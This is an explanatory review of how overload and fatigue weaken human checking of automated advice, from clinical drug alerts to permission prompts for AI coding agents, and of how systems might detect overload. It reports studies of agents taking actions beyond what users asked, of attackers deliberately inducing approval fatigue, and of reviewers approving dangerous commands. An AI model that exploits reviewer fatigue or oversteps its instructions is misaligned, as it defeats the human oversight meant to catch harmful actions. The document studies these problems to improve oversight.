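In most of the experiments so far, the load came from something other than the advice, such as a second task, time pressure or a night without sleep. An advice system can also overload its users by sending more alerts or requests than they can consider. People who receive so many alerts that they ignore them or respond with little thought are usually said to have "alert fatigue", even if they are not tired. For example, a rested doctor may dismiss a warning because the last fifty were useless.

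### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override most of the warnings. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite a review that put the override rate at between 49% and 96%. They tested two explanations: overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters, and desensitisation, in which alerts lose their effect as people get used to them.

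The data came from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders (for vaccines or cancer screening, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The table splits the clinicians at the median on each of three measures.

| | Reminders accepted, clinicians above the median | Reminders accepted, clinicians below the median |
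|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |

After adjustment for other differences, acceptance was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit. It was 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The number of visits made no significant difference. There was also no evidence of desensitisation, as acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

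Ancker and colleagues conclude that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them. But they compared clinicians with one another, so they did not show that the same doctor accepts fewer reminders on a day when she receives more. Visits per year is a crude measure of workload, since a part-time doctor may have few visits but be rushed at every one. Contrary to the overall conclusion, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders.

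After clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its later repeats for the same patient. This may have little to do with fatigue, because a doctor who has decided that a patient needs two drugs despite a known interaction has no reason to change her mind each time she renews the prescription.

The researchers did not check which overrides were mistakes, but an earlier chart review they describe did so for interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner. In that review, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence that too many alerts do harm, though the harm is the opposite of uncritical acceptance. A doctor who dismisses every alert avoids accepting wrong advice but also misses the benefit of the correct alerts.

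### Why false alarms lead to dismissal

The rule for when a check is worth the time it takes explains much of this. The less often alerts are right, the less time it is worth spending on each one. Suppose missing a problem does as much harm as losing 100 minutes. If one alert in 20 is right, it is worth spending up to 5 minutes investigating each alert. If one in 200 is right, it is worth spending only half a minute, and a sensible person will dismiss most alerts even if she has time to spare.

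The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms made staff less responsive, and in some hospitals staff deliberately disabled the alarms. Badly timed alerts can have the same effect as false ones. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician said that an alert about resuscitation, shown when they opened a patient's chart, was "not a priority" because they had opened the chart for something else.

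Another review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and the difference may arise because busier wards both generate more alerts and tire nurses more.

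Security analysts also receive more alerts about possible computer intrusions than they can investigate. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, gave people a simulated version of this job with an AI that recommended a severity rating for each alert. Over a long run of alerts, some participants gradually accepted more of the recommendations and spent less time on them. Others kept verifying and overriding the AI after it had misled them early on, even when its later recommendations were correct. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the groups probably differed in whether they noticed the early errors or how much they minded them.

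### Requests that users approve

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many ask for permission before actions that could do damage. These requests are advice too, but the quick response is to approve them so that the work can continue, rather than to dismiss them as with drug alerts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity named "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability in their submissions to a US government consultation. It also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce approval fatigue deliberately.

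Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are not agreeing to everything. But a plan is easier to understand than a command, and users may reject one because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

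Many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions may have risen partly because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer stop an action by refusing it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, so the interruption rate does not measure how often they caught something harmful.

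Fatigue is only one reason for approving without checking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners said their scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Sometimes the request does not contain enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains, which even a well-rested reviewer cannot judge from the prompt alone.

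### What a 97% approval rate can show

If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 99%. A reviewer who approves 97% has refused 30 requests, which could include all 10 harmful ones or none of them. Researchers therefore have to know which requests were harmful, because the approval rate alone doesn't show how well people check.

Most requests are probably harmless. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as apparently irreversible, although a reversible action can still do harm. The approval rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully a reviewer checks requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that an automated reviewer at OpenAI approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of artificial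 ones in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

Anthropic measured acceptance of harmful requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, and the other 86% approved it. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

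This is some of the most direct evidence that a long run of requests weakens checking, but it has problems. Anthropic published it to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The post does not say whether the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one was randomly assigned. If it was not, the testers who saw the dangerous prompt late may have included more people who click quickly and so get through more prompts.

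Even if the fall is real, tiredness may not be the cause. After fifty harmless requests, a fully alert tester could also reasonably expect the next one to be harmless. Researchers could then predict the problem by counting prompts, but not by measuring sleepiness.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found far more refusals when harmful requests were common. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those 7. The requests were also easier to understand than shell commands, so the frequency of harmful requests can't fully explain the difference from Anthropic's 14%.

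### Do tired people take the easiest response?

These cases suggest that tired or overloaded people generally choose whatever response takes the least effort, so the design of the system determines whether they accept too much advice or too little. Doctors dismiss alerts to finish the prescription, and programmers approve commands so the agent can finish the task. In both cases the quick response lets a pending action go ahead, which means rejecting the advice if the system recommends stopping and accepting it if the system recommends going on.

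The rule fits the laboratory findings that people sometimes ignore burdensome advice. It also fits research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked familiar.

But the quick response is usually also correct. Most drug alerts are unhelpful and most agents' requests are harmless, so people who had learned this would behave much like people who were saving effort. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the share of harmful requests constant and vary which response takes one click and which takes three. If effort matters most, tired people should accept more when accepting is easier and reject more when rejecting is easier.

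Other evidence counts against a simple version of the rule. The sleep-deprived students in Reichenbach's simulation could have confirmed each diagnosis without opening the readings, but they opened more readings than they did during the day. Some of Malamas and Koutras's participants kept verifying every recommendation, even though it was laborious. The default response probably matters most when a request is one of many, interrupts something else and seems unlikely to be important. It is a less reliable guide to what a tired person will do when checking is the main job.

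### Ten requests or two hundred

A person who sees fewer approval requests may catch a larger share of the harmful ones among them. In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 200 actions a day, of which 4 are harmful. One reviewer sees all 200 and catches 40% of the harmful ones, or 1.6 on average. Another sees only the 10 that the system ranks as riskiest, which include 3 of the 4 harmful actions. She catches 90% of those 3, or 2.7 on average, but the fourth goes ahead unreviewed.

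Her advantage depends on the ranking:

| Harmful actions among the 10 shown | Caught by the reviewer who sees 10 | Caught by the reviewer who sees 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

If one reviewer sees 10 requests, including 3 harmful ones, and another sees 200, and neither refuses anything harmless, the first approves 73% of her requests and the second approves 99.2%. Most of that gap comes from the mix of requests, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 70% of the 10 and 98% of the 200. If the 10 requests were picked at random, they would contain an average of only 0.2 harmful actions, and the first reviewer would catch almost nothing.

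The example also assumes that people check better when they see fewer requests, which Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt. Some participants set rules in advance for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those asked to approve each action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 had a participant's explicit approval. Eighteen requests may be too few to overload anyone, so removing seven may bring little relief. Writing the rules may also have made people feel protected. Limiting the number of requests still needs to be tested as a remedy.

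### Surveys of strain from using AI

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers for *Harvard Business Review*. "Brain fry" here means mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Workers who oversaw AI intensively, or whose workload had grown because of it, reported trouble focusing, slower decisions and headaches. This strain was linked to more errors and a stronger wish to leave the job. Workers who used AI to replace routine tasks reported less burnout.

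Consultants wrote the article, and its advice to employers, such as having a clear AI strategy and managing workloads, is the kind of help consultants sell. That doesn't make the survey answers wrong, but the survey didn't test workers on correct and incorrect AI output, so it can't show whether strained workers accepted more of the wrong output or just made more mistakes of their own.

For *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts*, Miranda, Parreño and Rivera (2026) collected accounts from 1,054 students at three universities in the Philippines and counted 310 responses as describing cognitive overload. The questions were leading. One asked in what ways frequent use of AI had "negatively affected" students' habits, motivation or focus. The results therefore show what kinds of strain students describe but are a poor guide to how common that strain is.

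The students' accounts also suggest that some tired users do check the AI's output. The researchers recorded 72 responses about mental exhaustion after checking many outputs, and 32 about feeling drained by having to verify everything. In another 59, students described asking the AI before trying to think. Like the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, those who reported the most strain from checking may have been the more careful ones, but nobody measured how much wrong advice either group accepted.

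## How well systems can infer overload and fatigue

A system can't observe overload or fatigue directly, so it has to infer them from signals it can record, such as typing speed or heart rate. To build a detector, designers choose which signals to use and collect examples already labelled by whether the person was overloaded. They train a statistical model to predict the labels from the signals, then test it on people whose data wasn't used in training. Finally, they set a threshold, the score at which the system treats a user as overloaded.

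A good test result means little if the labels are poor, because researchers mark the model's predictions against those same labels.

### Signals from behaviour and the body

Behavioural signals are easy to collect because a computer already receives every keystroke and click. Researchers have studied typing, response times and the path of the mouse. In *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (2021), Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues hypothesised that stress goes with a trade-off between the speed and the accuracy of mouse movements. A cursor that hovers or keeps changing direction may indicate hesitation. Designers of an advice system could also count how often a user accepts several recommendations in a row without opening any evidence, or search messages for phrases such as "let me rephrase".

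All of these signs are ambiguous. A pharmacist who accepts a recommendation in two seconds may have stopped reading, or she may have seen the same prescription a thousand times and recognised that the dose was right. We would expect a long run of fast acceptances from an overloaded user, but also from an expert with a reliable system. Slowness is also ambiguous, and Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Proactivity*, point out that a pause may mean that someone is planning, reading or consulting a colleague rather than struggling.

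Bodily signals include blinking, pupil size, heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Their clear advantage is that they continue when the user does nothing. Someone who has spent two hours watching a quiet screen produces few clicks to analyse but still blinks. However, measuring these signals requires equipment, and many things besides overload and fatigue change a person's pulse or make them sweat. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory research that combined several measures to estimate load with better than 90% accuracy, but it required eye trackers and sensors worn on the body.

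### Labels that disagree

Researchers can label a session for overload or fatigue by asking people how they felt, by making the task harder and assuming that load rose, or by treating a bodily measure as the standard. The choice of method matters little when the methods agree, as they sometimes do. In an experiment in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people who had a more complex dialogue with a chatbot reported more mental demand and took longer to respond.

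*Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (Liu, Chiossi and colleagues, January 2026), a study of online questionnaires, shows how different methods can give different results. The researchers gave 29 people 48 multiple-choice questions, some easy and some difficult, and put a 15-second countdown on half of them. They recorded mouse movements, eye activity, heart activity and skin conductance, and after each question the participants rated its difficulty and their own stress.

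With the countdown, people hovered less with the mouse and blinked less, and their skin conductance rose. When people said they felt stressed, their skin conductance was also higher, their pupils were wider and the mouse changed direction more often, but hovering and blinking did not clearly change. Skin conductance was lower when people rated a question as difficult, so someone who found a question both difficult and stressful might have an unremarkable reading. Heart rate had no significant relationship with the countdown, the difficulty of the questions or either rating.

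Response times in the same study show why speed is a poor guide to task difficulty. People took an average of 12.0 seconds to answer difficult questions with the countdown and 13.5 seconds to answer easy questions without it. A system that treated quick answers as a sign of an easy task would have judged the difficult questions to be easier.

Self-reported mental load can also be hard to interpret. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 software developers either one hour or four hours for a programming task with AI tools. The two groups reported almost the same mental load afterwards (3.63 and 3.56, p = 0.88). Perhaps the hurried developers kept their load down by handing more of the work to the AI. Their ratings would then be accurate but would not reveal that they were under pressure. Among Lyell and colleagues' medical students, by contrast, a high load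 may have been a sign that they were checking.

An advice system needs to predict whether a person is about to accept something wrong, and none of these labels measures that. The countdown in Liu, Chiossi and colleagues' study changed people's behaviour and physiology but not their accuracy. They answered 69% of the easy questions correctly without it and 68% with it, and 52% and 51% of the difficult ones. A detector could have recognised the time pressure perfectly without helping to predict mistakes.

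### Known users and new users

People differ in how they type, how often they blink and how fast their hearts beat. A model that learns these individual differences can therefore do well on the people it was trained on but badly on new people. Liu, Chiossi and colleagues tested for this in two ways. In one test, the model classified new answers from people whose other answers were in the training data. In the other, they trained the model on 28 people and tested it on the 29th, repeating this until each person had been left out once.

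The model chose among four states, which combined being relaxed or stressed with finding the question easy or difficult. The table shows the share it classified correctly using a random forest, the best of the three methods the researchers tried. A random forest combines the votes of many simple decision rules.

| Source of the labels | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown and difficulty set by the researchers | 45% | 35% |
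| Participants' own ratings | 52% | 46% |

Random guessing among four states would be right 25% of the time, so the signals contain some information, but the model was wrong about half the time even for known users. Response time was the most influential signal for telling the most relaxed state from the most stressed, but a model that used only response time scored 27%.

These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy. If one state is common, a model can score well above 25% by predicting it often. The macro F1 score, a stricter measure that weights rare and common states equally, was only 0.35 for known users and 0.32 for new ones on the participants' own ratings. The researchers also excluded questions that participants had rated as neutral, but a working system would have to handle users who are neither clearly relaxed nor clearly stressed.

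The results for "new" users also depended on data from those users, because the researchers rescaled each signal to the average and spread of that person's own data before training the model. This is a sensible way to handle individual differences, but it means a real system would have to record someone for a while, in both easy and hard conditions, before it could classify them this well.

### From the laboratory to the office

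To make the laboratory more like a workplace, Naegelin and colleagues (2023) had 90 people work in a simulated group office. They used mouse, keyboard and heart data to predict which of three levels of stress each person reported. Mouse and keyboard data together worked better than heart rate variation, with an average F1 score of 0.625, where 1 would be perfect. This result encouraged the idea that a detector would need no sensors beyond an ordinary computer. However, the study was about stress, which a person can feel without being overloaded.

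In a much larger earlier experiment, *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?*, Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021) had 994 people do four mouse tasks under either high or low stress. The two groups reported different levels of stress, so the manipulation worked, but neither conventional statistics nor machine learning revealed a clear, systematic link between stress and how people used the mouse. Each person took part in only one condition, so differences between people's hands, mice and habits could have hidden a modest effect. A system that compared each user with their own past behaviour might do better, but it would face the same difficulty with anyone it had not yet observed for long.

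Changes of task also make stress harder to detect in workplaces. An accountant who moves from emails to a spreadsheet will type less and click more, whether or not she is stressed. *Lessons From 3 Longitudinal Sensor-Based Human Behavior Assessment Field Studies* notes that earlier research on detecting stress from computer use took place in laboratories or in settings with very uniform tasks, such as student examinations. It describes two workplace pilots of 2 to 5 months, with 38 and 19 participants. The pilots were long enough to see how someone's habits drift, but with so few people it is hard to tell how well a detector would work for the rest of an organisation.

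### Inferring load from conversations with chatbots

*Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026) proposes that a chatbot score a user's cognitive load from the average length of their messages, how often they use phrases such as "wait" or "I mean", and how long they take to reply. The chatbot would change how it responds when the score passes a threshold. The paper acknowledges that this would be less precise than using sensors, but accepts this because the method is easy to deploy.

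It also includes a "dependency index", which is meant to identify people who lean on the chatbot too much and triggers friction when it is high:

dependency = (questions and requests ÷ statements) × ln(number of turns in the session).

The formula can give a user who questions the answers a dependence score ten times that of a user who approves them. Suppose one user takes 12 turns, 10 of them questions such as "Where does that figure come from?" and 2 of them statements. Her score is 5 × 2.48, or about 12. Another user also takes 12 turns, but makes 4 requests and replies "That looks fine" in the other 8. His score is 0.5 × 2.48, or about 1.2.

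In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that volunteers had held with ChatGPT or Gemini. They looked for two signs of difficulty: users repeating or rewording a request, and users asking for clarification after a misunderstanding. They state that these are not direct measures of cognitive load. Long answers were not always harder to follow. When answers were short, users repeated themselves less if the vocabulary was more varied, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer.

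Both signs depend on the user noticing a problem and acting on it. An overloaded user who accepts a confusing answer without comment, the case that matters most here, would not show up in these data.

Lepine and colleagues linked cognitive load, as estimated from transcripts, to the quality of people's work. They had 34 finance professionals value a company with help from GPT-4o, and divided the task into subtasks, which gave 1,178 observations. Software estimated the load from the complexity of the task itself and the "extraneous" load from the way the conversation presented it, for example when it jumped between topics. The negative association with work quality was about three times as strong for extraneous load as for load from the task itself. Quality tended to suffer most when the AI switched to another subtask without being asked.

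The researchers call their estimates proxies rather than direct measurements. The software scores the conversation, so two people with identical transcripts would get the same score even if one was fresh and the other exhausted. A disorganised conversation could also make a report worse without overloading anyone, because useful material ended up in the wrong place. The method may be better at finding chatbots that make work harder than at finding users who can't cope. Applying it to a new field is also laborious, because designers must break down the task and map its concepts again.

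*Predicting Cognitive Load from Speech and Interaction Dynamics in Dyadic Conversations* (Chowdhury, 2026) analysed recordings of 53 pairs of people doing nine tasks together. Time pressure was associated with people talking over each other and switching speakers, and mental demand was associated with one person doing more of the talking. Neither sign of load transfers easily to a typed chat, because the user and the chatbot take strict turns and the chatbot usually produces most of the words.

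### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms if overload is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions involve an overloaded user, and a detector flags 80% of those sessions (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It flags 80 overloaded sessions, but it also flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180. Only 80 of its 260 alarms, or 31%, are correct.

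In general, if b is the share of sessions that involve overload,

share of alarms that are right = (b × sensitivity) ÷ [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)].

At 95% specificity, false alarms fall to 45 and the share of alarms that are correct rises to 64%. The table shows results for different rates of overload, with sensitivity held at 80%.

| Overloaded sessions | Alarms that are right, 80% specificity | Alarms that are right, 95% specificity |
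|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% |

The same detector could therefore be useful in an emergency department and a nuisance in a quiet office. Raising the threshold increases specificity, but the detector will then miss more overloaded users. If sensitivity fell to 50% as specificity rose to 95%, the detector would give 50 true alarms and 45 false ones, and miss half of the overloaded sessions.

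A system that correctly detects overload may still be poor at detecting when users accept wrong advice. Suppose each of the 1,000 sessions contains one wrong recommendation, which overloaded users accept 40% of the time and others 30% of the time. These rates are invented, but the difference of 10 percentage points is larger than several experiments on time pressure found. Users would accept 310 wrong recommendations, 40 in the 100 overloaded sessions and 270 in the other 900. The detector with 80% sensitivity and specificity flags 26% of the sessions, and these contain 86 of the wrong acceptances, or 28%. Flagging the same number of sessions at random would catch about 26% on average.

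Even a perfect detector would flag only the 100 overloaded sessions, and 270 of the 310 wrong acceptances would happen in the others. Detecting overload can prevent a large share of errors only if overload is very common or makes people much more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Drowsiness warnings in vehicles

Vehicle drowsiness warnings are the most mature use of state detection, and regulators have written a performance test for them. EU Regulation 2021/1341 requires a warning when a driver's sleepiness reaches level 8 on the Karolinska scale, at which staying awake takes some effort. Manufacturers must test their systems on at least ten people. A system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, so it can miss more than half of the cases and still pass.

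That may be a reasonable standard for a warning that causes little inconvenience and could prevent a fatal crash. But sensitivity alone doesn't show how many warnings are right. If drivers became that sleepy on 20 of 1,000 trips, a system with 40% sensitivity would catch 8 of them. With 95% specificity, it would give warnings on 49 other trips, so only 14% of its warnings would be right. Drivers might learn to ignore the warnings, as doctors do with drug alerts.

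Overload and fatigue are also easier to detect in drivers than in office workers. A driver does one main task for a long time, the car can record steering and lane position continuously, and drifting out of the lane is itself the danger. An office worker switches between tasks and accepts wrong answers with the same click as right ones.

The Karolinska scale is a self-report, so the label problem remains even here. On the morning after a night without sleep, the sonar operators in Smith and colleagues' study rated themselves at about 8 on the scale, the level at which a car should warn its driver, but they showed no clear rise in how often they accepted wrong advice. A drowsiness warning could have correctly flagged every operator as drowsy without identifying those who were accepting more wrong advice.

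### Reading the situation instead of the person

Conklin and colleagues propose using what is happening around a reviewer to estimate how much that person can handle. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who monitors possible cyberattacks alongside other duties and is supposed to review an AI's reasoning about each alert. The submarine already records its depth, its manoeuvres and the number of vessels it is tracking. Under the proposed rules, load counts as high if there are more than 15 vessels or if the submarine has made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. When load is high, the system would send the sailor fewer low-value alerts.

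This avoids body sensors and the problem of differences in typing style, but it gives the same estimate for everyone in the room, whether or not they have just slept. The rules treat running deep as a low-load condition, although passive fatigue is most likely on a long, quiet watch. The system could therefore attribute the most spare capacity to a sailor who is struggling to stay awake.

The researchers present their central claim, that these data predict how well people review, as a hypothesis, and say the thresholds still need calibrating against recorded data and human performance. A fair test would give reviewers both sound and faulty AI reasoning, in busy and quiet conditions, and check whether the estimate predicts which faults they miss. The test should also compare the estimate with simpler predictors, such as how uncertain the AI is about each alert.

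### Measuring checking and reliance directly

A system that aims to prevent uncritical acceptance could measure what users do with the advice instead of inferring their mental state. The simplest method is to log whether they open independent evidence before accepting the advice. Among Reichenbach's students, error was associated with incomplete checking but not with sleepiness. Someone can verify a skipped check, although the log would miss checks made elsewhere, such as a phone call to the pharmacy, and Manzey and colleagues found that people can open a reading without taking it in.

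In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for other behaviour that goes with accepting errors. They had 77 people work with a chatbot on a quiz about survival equipment, a summary of an article and a plan for a trip to Copenhagen. They planted false information in the chatbot's answers, including 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip. The number of these errors left in people's finished work directly measures how much wrong advice they accepted, so this study avoids the label problem.

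In the trip task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the text. People who kept few errors pasted one to three times a minute and often revised the text. In both the trip and article tasks, careful reading at the start was a sign of low reliance. In the quiz, nine people who relied heavily on the chatbot paused and then questioned its answers, but ended up accepting them. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors. These participants were not careless, but they asked the chatbot to check its own answers. A detector that treated hesitation as a sign of caution would not have flagged them.

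Liu, Zhou and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. Their software found 154 groups of similar behaviour, and they kept the 54 whose link with reliance held up in separate test data. Because they used the test data to choose the groups, the patterns may be less dependable than they look, and the researchers would need fresh data to show that the groups predict anything. They also acknowledge that a tight deadline, low motivation or not knowing that chatbots make things up could produce the same behaviour as excessive trust.

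Padmakumar and colleagues measured how much of their work people hand over to AI. Software reconstructs a developer's steps from recordings of the screen, mouse and keyboard, and a language model estimates how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. If the developer took n steps with AI and the estimate is m, the offloading score is (m − n) ÷ m. A developer who took 60 steps instead of an estimated 100 would score 0.4.

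The average score was 0.451 for developers with one hour and 0.308 for those with four (p = 0.018). The researchers treat this as evidence that the score is valid, because they expected time pressure to increase reliance. The experiments on time pressure give only mixed support for the idea that it increases reliance on wrong advice, but people with less time may well delegate more work. Delegating is not a mistake in itself. Eleven developers had fairly high scores and still understood their code well, and five of them had used AI for features they did not know how to build. The correlation between the score and understanding of the code was only −0.145 across all 40 developers. It was −0.440 without those eleven, but a system would not know in advance whom to leave out.

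A user's record with advice that turned out to be wrong is a more direct guide to uncritical acceptance than signs of overload or fatigue. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who accepted many poor recommendations early on tended to keep doing so. Outside an experiment, it is hard to find out which advice was wrong. An organisation could wait for errors to come to light, or plant harmless ones and record who catches them, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues did.

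Planted errors give a precise estimate of the acceptance rate only in large numbers. If someone accepts 6 of 20, the estimate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. With 400 planted errors spread across a department, the margin falls to about 4.5 points. The method is therefore better suited to comparing shifts, teams or software versions than to judging whether one person is paying attention at a given moment.

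## What a system can do about an overloaded user

If a detector correctly infers that a pharmacist is overloaded, the system could warn her, suggest a break, take over some of her tasks, hand others back, delay its advice, add a step before she can accept it, postpone the decision or call a second reviewer. Any of these could help her or make things worse. Most of them could also help a pharmacist who isn't overloaded, so a response that works doesn't by itself justify detecting anyone's state.

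### Warnings and breaks

A warning is useful only if the person can act on it. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) describes devices that show drivers how alert they are so that they can decide whether to take a break. A truck driver can usually find somewhere to stop, but the only nurse on a ward can't leave it. She probably already knows that she is busy, so the warning only adds another alert. Even if she can take a break, she may return to a longer queue.

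Some warnings also fail to rouse people. In *Developing an EEG-based on-line closed-loop lapse detection and mitigation system*, 11 people steered a simulated car that drifted at random moments. A sound played when their attention lapsed, but it did not always improve their driving.

The largest reported benefits come from trucks. Seeing Machines sells a camera system called Guardian that monitors drivers' eyes, sets off a sound and a vibration when it detects drowsiness, and notifies the fleet's manager. The company's *Protect your fleet with Guardian* claims that the system reduces fatigue-related events by more than 90%. Its *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) summarises a 2017 study by Fitzharris, Liu, Stephens and Lenné of a commercial fleet in Australia. The researchers counted fatigue events before drivers received any feedback, then with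 alarms in the cab, and then with alarms and direct contact from managers. According to the company's summary, involving managers significantly reduced the number of events.

The maker had a stake in this result. Monash University's *World-first study tests distraction and fatigue in drivers*, which is about a later project, identifies Lenné as Seeing Machines' program lead. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the company also reported that episodes of driving with closed eyes fell by 100%, 75% and 71% in trials in three US fleets. These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of episodes, since a drop from two episodes to none would also be 100%.

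The alarms may well work, but drivers who know that a manager will call may sleep more before a shift, and that benefit would come from accountability rather than a well-timed warning. The counts of eye closures also came from the cameras that triggered the alarms, and fewer eye closures do not necessarily mean fewer crashes. They are even weaker evidence that alarms would make people less likely to accept wrong advice.

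### Taking over tasks and handing them back

If other tasks compete for the attention a user needs to check automated advice, the system can take over some of them, which should leave more attention for checking. But the user then depends on the automation for more of the work and has to monitor each task it takes over. In Ranes and colleagues' study, aviators did not report a lower workload when they used more automation. Suddenly changing which tasks the system handles can also leave users unsure which are still theirs.

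Afergan (2014), who worked on a drone simulator, suggested two ways to limit the harm when a system misjudges a user's state. The system should act only when it is highly confident, and it should change only the parts of the display that the user has no reason to monitor. A hospital system that followed this advice could hide routine messages from a busy doctor but would leave the patient's record alone. It would also miss many overloaded doctors because it requires high confidence before acting.

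People stop watching a task once a machine does it, and handing the task back, even to a busy person, addresses that problem. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three 30-minute sessions with the same three tasks as the 1993 complacency experiments, again with an automatic routine monitoring the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, people took them over only if they had missed too many of the routine's failures up to that point. The control groups left the gauges automated throughout.

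All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that could take over the gauges detected significantly more failures than before. Giving everyone a turn at manual control at a fixed time therefore worked without any information about who needed one. Even the selective version relied on missed failures, not on signs of overload or fatigue.

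*Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007) found that shorter turns of manual control had a less lasting benefit. Jones had 54 students do four 25-minute sessions, and half of the students repeatedly took manual control for five minutes. They detected more malfunctions during those five minutes, but not after the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short to change how people monitor, or the 1996 result may not be very robust. With only nine students in each combination of group and reliability level, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

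Both experiments measured missed failures rather than acceptance of wrong advice. They support handing tasks back to people who have stopped paying attention to them, but someone who is already dropping tasks might drop the returned task too.

### Why the timing needs its own test

In 2007, Wilson and Russell reported that aid triggered by operators' physiological signals improved their performance in a simulated drone task. People usually do better with help than without it, whenever it arrives, so to show that the signals mattered, researchers have to compare signal-triggered aid with the same aid given at times unrelated to the operator's state. *Teaming With Technology*, a review of adaptive automation, left out demonstrations that had no control condition, but a control group that gets no aid can't show whether the timing mattered.

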